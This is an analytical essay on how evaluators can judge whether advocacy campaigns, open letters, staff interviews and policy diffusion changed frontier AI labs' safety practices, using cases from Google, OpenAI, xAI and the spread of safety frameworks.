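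If the institute received Gemini 3 before its public release, Google had changed its practice since Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the late access in March 2025 may have been a lapse. If the institute had routinely tested earlier Gemini models before release, Google would only have resumed its usual practice. The fuller report also fits a plan, described to Fortune by a Google spokesperson in April 2025, to publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still showed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

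A new glossary in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines deployment as any release to anyone outside the company, including small private ones, which is broader than the campaigners' definition. Google must assess a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before its first external deployment, though it can exempt low-risk models. The change isn't a clear win for the letter, because the definition determines when Google tests a model, and the campaigners wanted one that would determine when it publishes.

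California's law explains the new definition better than the letter does. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and it requires developers to publish a report no later than the day they deploy. Google added the glossary less than four months after the law took effect and almost eight months after the letter. Google lists METR, the British government and other labs among the influences on its framework, and it includes the page where Anthropic explains how it complies with the California law. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, criticizes the framework for its thin section on governance and its limited accountability to outsiders. It also points out that this was the only version Google issued without a press release. A company trying to satisfy public critics would probably have advertised the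 change, so the lack of a press release is weak evidence against the letter's influence.

Google released its next generation more cautiously. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Thirteen days later, it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes its approach to the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google's reporting has therefore improved since the first weeks of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By 2026, though, a lab that reported as little as Google did then would have risked breaking California law.

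PauseAI also had a political aim, writing in its background document that holding Google to account would make future AI regulation easier to pass. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said before the 2024 election that he would require leading labs to share their safety tests, but the government's plans had since been delayed. The letter got 63 parliamentarians to take a position, which could affect that legislation more than it affects Google's model cards. An evaluation of Google alone would not detect this effect.

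### Who kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control?

The campaign over OpenAI's structure worked mainly through officials who could compel the company to act. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up and controlled a for-profit company. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits and foundations, pressed the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In April 2025 *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to keep the nonprofit in control.

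On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. He credited them without saying what any of them changed. By "civic leaders" he may have meant the coalitions, or he may have meant the commission of community advisers that OpenAI had itself recruited that spring.

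The statement also leaves out Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and was suing to stop the conversion. In March a federal judge had refused to block the conversion immediately but offered an early trial. OpenAI had something to gain by thanking nonprofits but not by thanking Musk, so his absence isn't evidence that the lawsuit had no effect.

The attorneys general complicate the coalitions' claim because they had legal power over the outcome. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and either official could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. To show influence through the officials, the coalitions need evidence that they changed what the officials demanded. The coalitions did not start Delaware's review, since Jennings had told a court in December 2024 that she was examining the plan. They may still have supplied legal arguments or persuaded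 the officials that voters cared.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI would have given up nonprofit control if the attorneys general had not resisted, and a 20 percent chance that the attorneys general would not have resisted without the coalitions. If the two judgments are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that the outcome depended on the coalitions in this way. The second figure is more worth investigating because officials keep correspondence and meeting records, and public-records laws may make some of these easier to obtain than a lab's internal messages.

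OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025 that met the campaign's central request in legal terms. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new corporation's directors. One of the conditions the attorneys general attached also lets a safety committee of the foundation halt the release of a model.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI now trains or releases models differently. The foundation's and the company's boards had almost the same members when the restructuring took effect, so critics doubted that the foundation would ever overrule the company. The safety committee's power to halt a release would count as a change in practice if the committee used it to delay a launch that managers wanted.

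### The letter that asked for six months

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

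No lab announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it said the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests Google reported. Musk launched xAI in July, less than four months after signing.

In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He gave no sign that the letter calling for a six-month pause was the reason, and he criticized it for lacking technical detail. A lab that has just finished one large model may have no plans to start the next within six months, so OpenAI could have done what the letter asked without changing its schedule. Someone who looked only at what labs did might therefore count this as a success for the letter even if it had no effect.

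The letter got enormous press coverage, and it may have made politicians more willing to discuss severe risks from AI. That effect would be separate from the letter's stated goal and would need its own evidence. Evaluators should also decide in advance how long to wait for a result. Without a time limit, someone could count Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 as a success for a letter published more than three and a half years earlier.

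### Counting only the successes

An evaluator who examined only the OpenAI campaign might conclude that coalitions can change a lab's plans within months, while one who examined only the pause letter might decide that open letters are useless. Funders see far more accounts of successful campaigns, because organizations put their victories in annual reports and seldom commission studies of requests that a lab ignored. Journalists add to the imbalance because they are more likely to cover a company that reverses a decision than one that doesn't answer a letter.

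Selective reporting can make campaigning look effective even when it has no effect. Suppose twenty organizations each ask a lab for a different change, and the lab had a 15 percent chance of making each change within a year whether or not anyone asked. On average, three organizations will see their request met, and there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will. If three do, and only those three publish case studies, every published campaign will have been followed by the change it asked for. Process tracing might expose some of the coincidences, but a funder who never hears about the other seventeen campaigns won't know how common coincidences are.

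Judging campaigns by their success rate also favors small requests. A company has a reason to give in when continued criticism would hurt it more than complying. Naming three testers did Google almost no harm, and xAI had already said publicly that it would finish its framework. Going six months without training a larger model would have hurt a lab far more, and perhaps lost it its lead. An organization could get a perfect record by asking labs only for things they were about to do. One whose requests fail nine times out of ten might achieve more if the request that succeeded made a lab hold back a dangerous model.

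Campaigners could correct much of this by registering each request when they make it, with the lab's name, the exact change, the deadline and the evidence that would count as success, and then reporting on every request, including those that failed. The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul promises was similarly complete, covering all sixteen companies and reporting the failures. A register of an organization's own requests would be less flattering to the organization, because it would also show how often its campaigns had failed.

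| Campaign | Request met? | Practice changed? | Evidence for the campaign's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project on xAI's framework (2025) | Yes, 102 days after the deadline | Unclear; xAI describes safeguards but not when it built them | Weak; xAI had already promised the framework, and EU rules were taking effect |
| PauseAI UK on Google's safety reports (2025) | Partly | Possibly, if the UK institute now gets models earlier than it used to | Strong for one disclosure about Gemini 2.5 Pro, weak for later changes |
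| Coalitions on control of OpenAI (2025) | Yes, in law | Legal control stayed with the nonprofit; effect on releases unknown | Moderate for a contribution, weak for attribution |
| Future of Life Institute's pause letter (2023) | No | No | None for a pause |

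## What can interviews with lab staff establish?

Outsiders can't tell why xAI finished its safety framework in August 2025 instead of May or December, but some people at xAI probably can. Widner, who has written about getting reliable information from interviews, says that people who were present are usually essential for understanding motives, choices and unexpected obstacles. But even they saw only what happened, so they have to estimate what would have happened without an outside organization, though they have better information for this than anyone else.

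### Asking for the counterfactual

In a counterfactual interview, the evaluator asks people who took part in a decision what would have happened, and when, if the organization had not acted. Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic's jailbreak defenses depended on its policy is this kind of testimony.

The order of the questions matters. Someone who hears the nonprofit's name at the start may spend the rest of the interview looking for ways it mattered. For the invented lab that began testing models before internal use after a nonprofit's request, the interviewer could ask:

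1. When did the company decide to test models before staff use them, and who decided?
2. What led to the decision? Was there anything else?
3. What was the plan three months earlier? Did it have a date, a budget or a person in charge?
4. Did an internal incident, a competitor, a customer or an expected law play a part?
5. Which outside groups do you remember asking for such tests, and when did you hear from them?
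6. This nonprofit sent a request in March. What, if anything, did it change?
7. Suppose the request had never arrived. How likely is it that the tests would have started on the same date, later, or not within two years? If later, by how much?
8. Who would disagree with you, and which documents would show who is right?

An informant who brings up the nonprofit in answer to question 2 provides better evidence than one who agrees in question 6 that it helped. Question 3 produces details that the evaluator can check against budgets and calendars.

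The interviewer should also ask question 7 about the other causes, so that the evaluator doesn't credit the same months to two of them. The interviewer can also check the answers by asking about a group that never requested such tests. Informants who credit that group too are probably being polite or guessing.

Tsui found that published evaluations of influencing work often don't state their methods clearly. Publishing the interview questions in the order they were asked would let readers judge how much the interviewer prompted the answers.

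### From answers to months

Suppose the evaluator looks at the 24 months after the invented lab started its tests. On average, informants give a 10 percent chance that the tests would have started on the same date anyway, a 70 percent chance that they would have started six months later, and a 20 percent chance that they would not have started within those 24 months.

| Without the request, the tests would have started | Probability | Months gained | Probability × months |
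|---|---|---|---|
| On the same date | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Six months later | 70% | 6 | 4.2 |
| Not within the window | 20% | 24 | 4.8 |
| **Expected gain** | | | **9.0** |

More than half of the nine months comes from the 20 percent chance that the lab would not have started the tests within the window. This chance is also the hardest for informants to judge, because it depends on two years of events that never took place. Every ten percentage points moved from "six months later" to "not within the window" add 1.8 months to the estimate.

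| Not within the window | Six months later | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 5.4 months |
| 10% | 80% | 7.2 months |
| 20% | 70% | 9.0 months |
| 30% | 60% | 10.8 months |
| 40% | 50% | 12.6 months |

The result also depends on the length of the window. With the same probabilities, a 12-month window gives 6.6 months and a 36-month window gives 11.4, so the evaluator should set the window before hearing the answers.

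An average can also hide disagreement. With five informants, the 20 percent could come from one who is certain the lab would never have started the tests and four who rule that out. Excluding the one informant's answer lowers the expected gain to 5.25 months, so the evaluator needs to find out why that person is so sure. A finance director who had twice refused to pay for the tests would know something the others might not. A researcher with friends at the nonprofit might be giving it credit only out of loyalty.

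### How informants go wrong

Political scientists have long asked people who had influence over a decision, and have compared the answers with other measures. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews three approaches: process tracing, "attributed influence" and "preference attainment". To measure attributed influence, researchers ask groups to rate their own or each other's influence, or ask expert observers to rate it. This is fairly simple, and respondents can consider every route by which a group might have had an effect. But the ratings measure perceptions of influence, which may be wrong.

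Interviews can misjudge the nonprofit's effect partly because memory is unreliable. Dür notes that people impose what they know now on what they remember, and make stories out of unconnected events. After a lab has tested models early for a year, the practice may seem so sensible that staff think it was inevitable and understate the nonprofit's effect. Others may overstate it because they remember one lively meeting as the turning point.

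People also invent reasons afterward without meaning to deceive anyone. A manager might approve the tests because a delayed launch left the testing team with nothing to do, then a year later sincerely remember worrying about safety. Interviewers can catch this mistake more easily if they ask what the manager did and wrote at the time before they ask why.

Politeness and self-interest can distort answers in either direction. Dür writes that advocacy groups may exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down so that opponents don't organize against them. He quotes an earlier research review, which found that groups claim impact while decision makers loudly claim "freedom from any outside influence". Lab staff may be more willing to admit influence from allies, so in interviews they will tend to give friendly advisers more credit than hostile campaigners who had the same effect.

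Informants also give credit to whoever they remember. Dür warns that a few prominent cases can shape experts' ratings of a group, and that these ratings tend to repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. Lab staff might credit a well-known director who spoke at a conference and forget the consultant whose memo they used.

Many informants don't know why their superiors made a decision. The head of testing may believe the nonprofit's request persuaded the chief executive to run the tests, when the chief executive had already promised them to a large customer. The interviewer should separate what each person saw from what they heard or assumed. It also helps to look beyond the people who are easiest to reach. Researchers studying the EU often end up interviewing European Commission officials in Brussels, according to Dür, and those officials may have a stake in one version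 of events. At a lab, the easiest people to reach are likely to be policy and communications staff, who may have had no part in an engineering decision.

Researchers using the preference attainment approach compare the outcome with what each group wanted. They can detect influence that nobody saw or admits, but they can also mistake coincidence for influence. Dür thinks preference attainment probably overestimates influence, while process tracing underestimates it because researchers may take missing evidence as a sign that there was no influence.

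Other measures can contradict common beliefs about who has influence. In a large American project, researchers chose 98 issues by asking randomly selected lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. They found that a group's money only weakly predicted its success, and that business groups did only slightly better than others. Experts asked to name the most influential lobbyists might well have named the richest.

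Dür describes one way to combine the approaches, Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren's EAR instrument. It uses a group's view of its own influence (ego), other key players' views of that influence (alter) and the researcher's own analysis. For the invented lab, these would be the nonprofit's account, the accounts of lab staff and rival groups, and the evaluator's reading of budgets and drafts. Dür offers no rule for reconciling conflicting results. Documents from before the decision should usually count for more than memories, and the evaluator can use likelihood ratios to work out how much more.

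### Interviews that hide the question

In a bellwether interview, an evaluator questions influential people whose jobs require them to follow many policy issues, without telling them beforehand which issue the evaluation is about. The Harvard Family Research Project developed the method while evaluating the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's ten-year program to bring universal preschool to California.

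Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes interviews in which respondents knew only that the topic would be education policy for children. The interviewer first asked for the top three issues of any kind on California's agenda, so anyone who named preschool then did so unprompted. Later questions dealt with preschool directly, including how likely the state was to adopt it within five years.

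In *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, Coffman and Reed recommend that at least half the respondents have no special connection to the issue, so that their knowledge of it is more likely to have come from the campaign. Interviewers spoke to 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. Coffman and Reed say the answers helped the foundation and its grantees with strategy and messaging, but they don't report how many respondents named preschool.

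An evaluator could ask a lab's product managers, security staff and investors which three outside concerns had most affected its releases that year. If more of them mentioned early testing after a campaign than before it, the subject had probably gained attention, but that would not show that the campaign had changed a decision. AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, describes using this method before and after a campaign on library funding.

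The Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP) goes further by withholding details of the project under evaluation from both the interviewer and the respondent where possible. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* calls these interviews "double blindfolded". The aim is to reduce what Copestake and Remnant (2014), in *Assessing Rural Transformations*, call pro-project bias, in which people distort what they know, consciously or not, to help keep a project going.

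Copestake and Remnant tested the protocol on four rural development projects in Malawi and Ethiopia. The University of Bath hired local researchers, who had no contact with the charities and didn't know which project they were studying. The researchers told villagers they were studying general changes in farmers' livelihoods and food security. They interviewed eight households for the pilots in Malawi and later 16 in Ethiopia, with four focus groups in each case. The pilots had no control group because the method relies on people's own explanations of what changed their lives. Copestake and Remnant concluded that the method was worth developing further, though they describe the blinding of respondents as partial.

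Hiding the sponsor's identity from lab staff would be harder, because few groups ask for any particular safety practice and respondents might guess which one paid for the study. The interviewer could still work without knowing who the sponsor is. The evaluator should reveal the sponsor afterward and let respondents withdraw their answers, because what they say could harm their careers.

Copestake and Remnant also suggest when to believe such testimony. There should be strong evidence that both the project and the change happened. A range of people should describe the project as necessary to the change and independently give consistent explanations. The evaluator should also be able to rule out other reasons for what they say. Explanations from lab employees who discussed a decision with each other for months aren't independent.

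### Opponents, leavers and forecasts

Interviewing people with different interests can reveal biases that a group of allies would share. A product manager whose launch was delayed by new tests has no reason to flatter the nonprofit that asked for them, but may blame outsiders for a decision their own boss made. Former employees have less to fear from the lab but know little about what happened after they left.

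Dür and Dirk De Bièvre studied European trade policy using a survey and process tracing. Dür reports that both sides complained of having little influence. Nongovernmental organizations said business had a great deal, while business lobbyists said they had little compared with nongovernmental organizations. An evaluator who interviewed only one side would have heard a clear answer that the other side contradicted. Averaging the two answers would not have solved the problem, because both sides may have had reasons to look weak.

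To guard against hindsight, the evaluator could collect written forecasts before the nonprofit sends its request, asking people inside and outside the lab how likely early tests are within 24 months if no outside group asks for them. Suppose they say 30 percent, and the date they predict for any such tests turns out to be six months after the lab actually started. The expected gain would then be 18.6 months, about twice the figure from the later interviews.

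The higher figure isn't necessarily right. Forecasters can't foresee an incident that later frightens the lab's managers and would have led to the tests anyway. Staff interviewed later know about the incident, but they also know that the tests happened, which makes the tests seem more inevitable. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to look for events that could explain it.

If nobody collected forecasts, interviewing people soon after events can at least limit forgetting. The research group Innovation Network developed the "intense period debrief" in 2006, while evaluating a coalition for American immigration reform whose leaders were too busy for interviews during a push in Congress. Shortly after such a period, the evaluators asked what had happened, including in private.

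### What lab staff can't safely say

Confidentiality agreements especially limit counterfactual interviews, because the most useful questions are about unpublished plans. An employee may be free to explain an announced testing policy, but not to reveal that managers had already budgeted for it or that a customer had threatened to leave. Even assessors inside a lab, such as Apollo Research at OpenAI, face these limits.

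Current and former employees who still hold shares have a financial reason to describe a change as the company's own responsible choice. Many also have friends or former colleagues at the organizations an evaluator would ask about.

The careers of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, show how close the ties between lab staff and outside organizations can be. According to their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Such experience makes people better at safety work, but asking Balesni whether Apollo had influenced OpenAI would have meant asking him to judge his former employer.

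The dismissals, which became public on October 1, 2026, also gave OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. A company spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers broke OpenAI's rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to the researchers' contact with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

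The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.

Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but the IT department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning monitorable and, according to the letter, discussed this work with board members and top executives. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

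Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which account is right, but either would make staff more reluctant to talk to an evaluator. If OpenAI is right, employees have seen that they can lose their jobs for mishandling sensitive information. If the researchers are right, even conversations that are part of someone's job can be risky. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and asks the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. It also says the writers' former colleagues have become afraid to speak. That claim comes from three former employees with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of current staff.

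*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later in October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

Fear affects who agrees to an interview as well as what they say. Staff who have the company's permission to speak may give its preferred account, and people it dismissed may give the least favorable one. Anonymity protects staff only to a limited extent when four or five people took part in a decision, because their managers could easily work out who described it. An evaluator can ask the lab for written permission for staff to discuss named topics, and report whether the lab refused.

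### Seventeen experts on industry influence

Interviews are better for finding out how influence happens than for measuring how much effect it has. A study of influence in the other direction, from AI companies to government, illustrates the difference. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. They wanted to know how companies might bring about regulatory capture, in which policy serves an industry at the public's expense.

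They chose interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Interviewees saw a table of possible mechanisms, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI policy at the time. The most common answers, as Wei and colleagues counted them, were:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) | 15 |
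| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influencing researchers who advise policymakers) | 10 |
| Information management (choosing what policymakers learn) | 9 |
| Status (policymakers' deference to prestigious people) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These counts don't show that agenda-setting had more effect than lobbying. Fifteen experts could all mention a channel that changes policy slightly, while only a few know about a private meeting that stopped a bill. The table may also have prompted interviewees to mention mechanisms they would not otherwise have thought of. And although they named many channels through which companies tried to influence policy, most did not believe that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

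Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. That may have avoided some self-serving answers, but it also left out people who could have described what companies were trying to achieve. A similar study of influence on labs would need to interview those people. It could ask them whether outside ideas usually reach decision makers through new recruits, customers, board members or the press. Their answers would help an evaluator choose whom to interview about a particular decision.

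## What does the spread of safety frameworks between labs show?

METR's proposal may have affected labs that METR never advised, if those labs adopted safety frameworks because Anthropic had one. Eleven other companies published frameworks within about 18 months of Anthropic's. METR and Anthropic both claim credit for this. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic says its policy encouraged other companies, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

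Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one body's adoption of a policy makes others more likely to adopt it. They mostly study governments. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), introducing a collection of papers on the spread of markets and democracy, start from the null hypothesis that each government decides independently, in response to its own conditions. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, in which policies become more alike for whatever reason. Similar frameworks at twelve labs wouldn't rule out independent decisions, because each lab could have written its own without reading another's.

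### Why one lab might follow another

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied how three kinds of antismoking law spread among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They tested the same four mechanisms that Simmons and colleagues describe. The table applies these mechanisms to labs and extends them to wording, which neither study examined.

| Mechanism | Why a lab adopts | Timing | Order | Wording |
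|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Earlier frameworks worked | After results appear, and for years afterward | Any lab that can see the results | Keeps the parts that worked |
| Competition | Customers or recruits prefer labs that have one | Whenever direct rivals gain an advantage | Direct rivals first | Matches what customers compare |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a respected leader | Quickly or not at all | The leader, then labs of lower standing | Copies the leader, even where the text doesn't fit |
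| Coercion | A government or other powerful body demands it | Near a deadline | Labs that the body has power over | Follows the official text |

Shipan and Volden distinguish learning from imitation with two childhood examples. Avoiding the stove after seeing someone get burned is learning, while jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitation.

Competition can also discourage adoption. A city that bans smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town, and Shipan and Volden found that cities hesitated to pass bans while their neighbors had none. A lab that promises to pause faces a similar problem if its rivals have made no such promise.

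Simmons and colleagues argue that outside experts and advocacy groups contribute to imitation, which they call emulation, by offering seemingly disinterested arguments for a policy until governments come to see it as the proper thing to have. METR could have influenced labs in this way.

In practice the mechanisms overlap, as Shipan and Volden acknowledge. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) reviewed 114 articles on diffusion and found that researchers used the same indicators for different mechanisms.

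### Estimating the chance of adoption

Researchers usually study diffusion with event-history models, which estimate how likely each body is to adopt a policy in each period. A simple version for labs would be:

log[h ÷ (1 − h)] = a + b₁L + b₂C + b₃I + b₄G + b₅M + cX

- h is the hazard, the probability that a lab adopts a framework in a given quarter if it has not already done so.
- a is the baseline, which can differ from quarter to quarter.
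- L is the evidence available from earlier adopters.
- C is the pressure from direct competitors.
- I is 1 if a leading lab has adopted a framework and 0 if not.
- G is 1 if a government demands a framework and 0 if not.
- M is 1 if METR has advised the lab and 0 if not.
- X is a characteristic of the lab itself, such as the size of its safety team.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption. Each b shows how much one influence raises or lowers the log odds, and c does the same for the lab's own characteristic. A lab leaves the data once it adopts, because only first adoptions count.

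Shipan and Volden's results show why the model should include all these terms. When they tested imitation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a law if its nearest bigger neighbor had one. When they included all four mechanisms, the neighbor's law raised the odds of adoption by only 58 percent (a coefficient of 0.456), because much of what had looked like imitation was learning. When they used the neighbor's law from two years earlier, the increase fell to about 28 percent, as one would expect if cities imitate quickly or not at all.

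Even a large b₅ would not prove that METR persuaded anyone, because a lab that had already decided to write a safety policy might have asked METR for help. On its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR offers support to labs exploring such policies.

Dyadic models test whether one member of a pair moves its policy toward the other's. They can show who follows whom, but Boehmke, in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, found a flaw in the standard model. Members that act independently can appear to copy earlier adopters just because they adopt later. Anthropic published first, so the standard model would count every later framework as a move toward Anthropic's. Boehmke corrects this by counting only cases in which one member had an opportunity to copy the other.

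The small number of labs is a bigger problem. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) reran the same model as each of 83 policies spread to at least 42 American states. Estimates of neighbors' influence changed substantially when the model included fewer than about 20 adoptions, and some results gained or lost statistical significance much later. With twelve frameworks, an evaluator could get an impressive value for b₅ by chance, so the equation is more useful as a list of rival explanations to investigate.

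### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes a test version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
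| Summer 2024 | Magic and Naver publish frameworks |
| Early 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft) and Nvidia publish frameworks |

OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic, which fits "within a few months." Google DeepMind took 241 days, or nearly eight months, which is long for "a few months." It published four days before the Seoul summit, where its parent company promised a framework. The summit explains that date better than Anthropic's example does, though Google DeepMind could have been working on the text for months.

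OpenAI's speed is consistent with imitating Anthropic, but also with a plan that predated Anthropic's announcement. In late October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI told the British government that it was developing a "risk-informed development policy". Amodei spent about three months on Anthropic's policy. If OpenAI needed as long, it began at about the time Anthropic published, and could have started a few weeks before or after. OpenAI's earliest drafts would show which, but they aren't public.

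Learning is the least likely explanation, at least in the strict sense of copying something that has worked. Anthropic didn't activate its ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025, after all twelve frameworks had appeared. Until then, nobody could see how well the stricter half of its policy worked, and other labs could learn only that a company could publish such a document without obvious harm to its business.

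The Seoul commitments had a more visible effect on timing. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. The next table shows a rough hazard for each quarter, which is the number of new frameworks divided by the number of labs still without one. All 20 companies count as potential adopters from October 2023.

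| Period | Labs without a framework at the start | New frameworks | Hazard per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to December 2024 | 19 | 4 | About 5% |
| January to March 2025 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| April to December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Adoption jumped around the deadline and then stopped. If labs had mainly been learning from or competing with each other, adoption should have continued, because each new framework would have given the remaining labs more evidence and put more pressure on them. The pattern looks more like what Simmons and colleagues count as a mild form of coercion, in which powerful governments set expectations without threatening anyone. They say a researcher who claims this must identify who applied the pressure, show that they favored the policy, and trace how it reached those who adopted it. All three are on record for Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments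 hosted the summit and obtained signed promises with a deadline.

The total has not visibly grown since. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, and METR counted 12 in December. METR lists six of the other eight signatories as having published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found frameworks at five of the nine companies it grades. Its sample is different, so the lower count doesn't mean that any company withdrew a framework.

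### Shared causes

Robert Franzese and Jude Hays, in the newsletter of the IPSA Committee on Concepts & Methods (2008), give three reasons why connected bodies may behave alike. The bodies may respond to the same outside events, which Franzese and Hays call common exposure. They may influence each other. Or their behavior may have created the connection, as when countries trade more because they signed the same treaty. All three produce similar data, and a researcher who measures common exposure badly will tend to overestimate influence.

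Labs were exposed to many of the same influences in 2023. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and the British technology secretary asked several labs for their safety policies in the same month that Anthropic published its own. OpenAI's October statement was a response to that request, and OpenAI might have written much the same statement if Anthropic had published nothing.

Ideas also spread when staff change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and staff have moved between the leading labs ever since. If a researcher who had worked on one lab's framework wrote another's, the policy would have spread without either company's leaders paying attention to the other. Franzese and Hays mention this route, in which part of one unit physically moves into another. An evaluator could check for it by looking up where the people who drafted each framework had worked before.

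Laws are now a common cause too. California's transparency law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. New York's RAISE Act also requires frameworks, according to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

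The first twelve frameworks all existed by March 2025, before California passed its law and the EU finished its code, so these rules can't have directly caused them. Some companies may have expected regulation and prepared for it.

METR may have influenced labs through the new laws, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the laws only as an alternative explanation. Karnofsky says RSPs were partly meant to try out rules that governments could later require, and Anthropic says the principles behind such policies informed the laws. If METR's idea shaped California's law, and the law then made a lab write a better framework, METR contributed indirectly. A model that subtracts the law's effect would subtract that contribution too. To show this contribution, METR would need evidence from the legislative process, such as early drafts of the bill or testimony from the people who wrote it. Anthropic's statement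 alone is weak evidence, because the company benefits if its own policy is seen as the model for regulation.

### Tracing the wording

In August 2024, METR identified nine elements shared by the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It looked for the same nine in the other companies' frameworks in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and updated the counts that December.

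| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 |
| Schedule for tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
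| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

By December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements. Cohere had only four, and its framework deals more with harms such as malware and discrimination than with catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often they require tests, and how far their safeguards go. Some provide for deleting a model's weights, while others provide only for pausing development.

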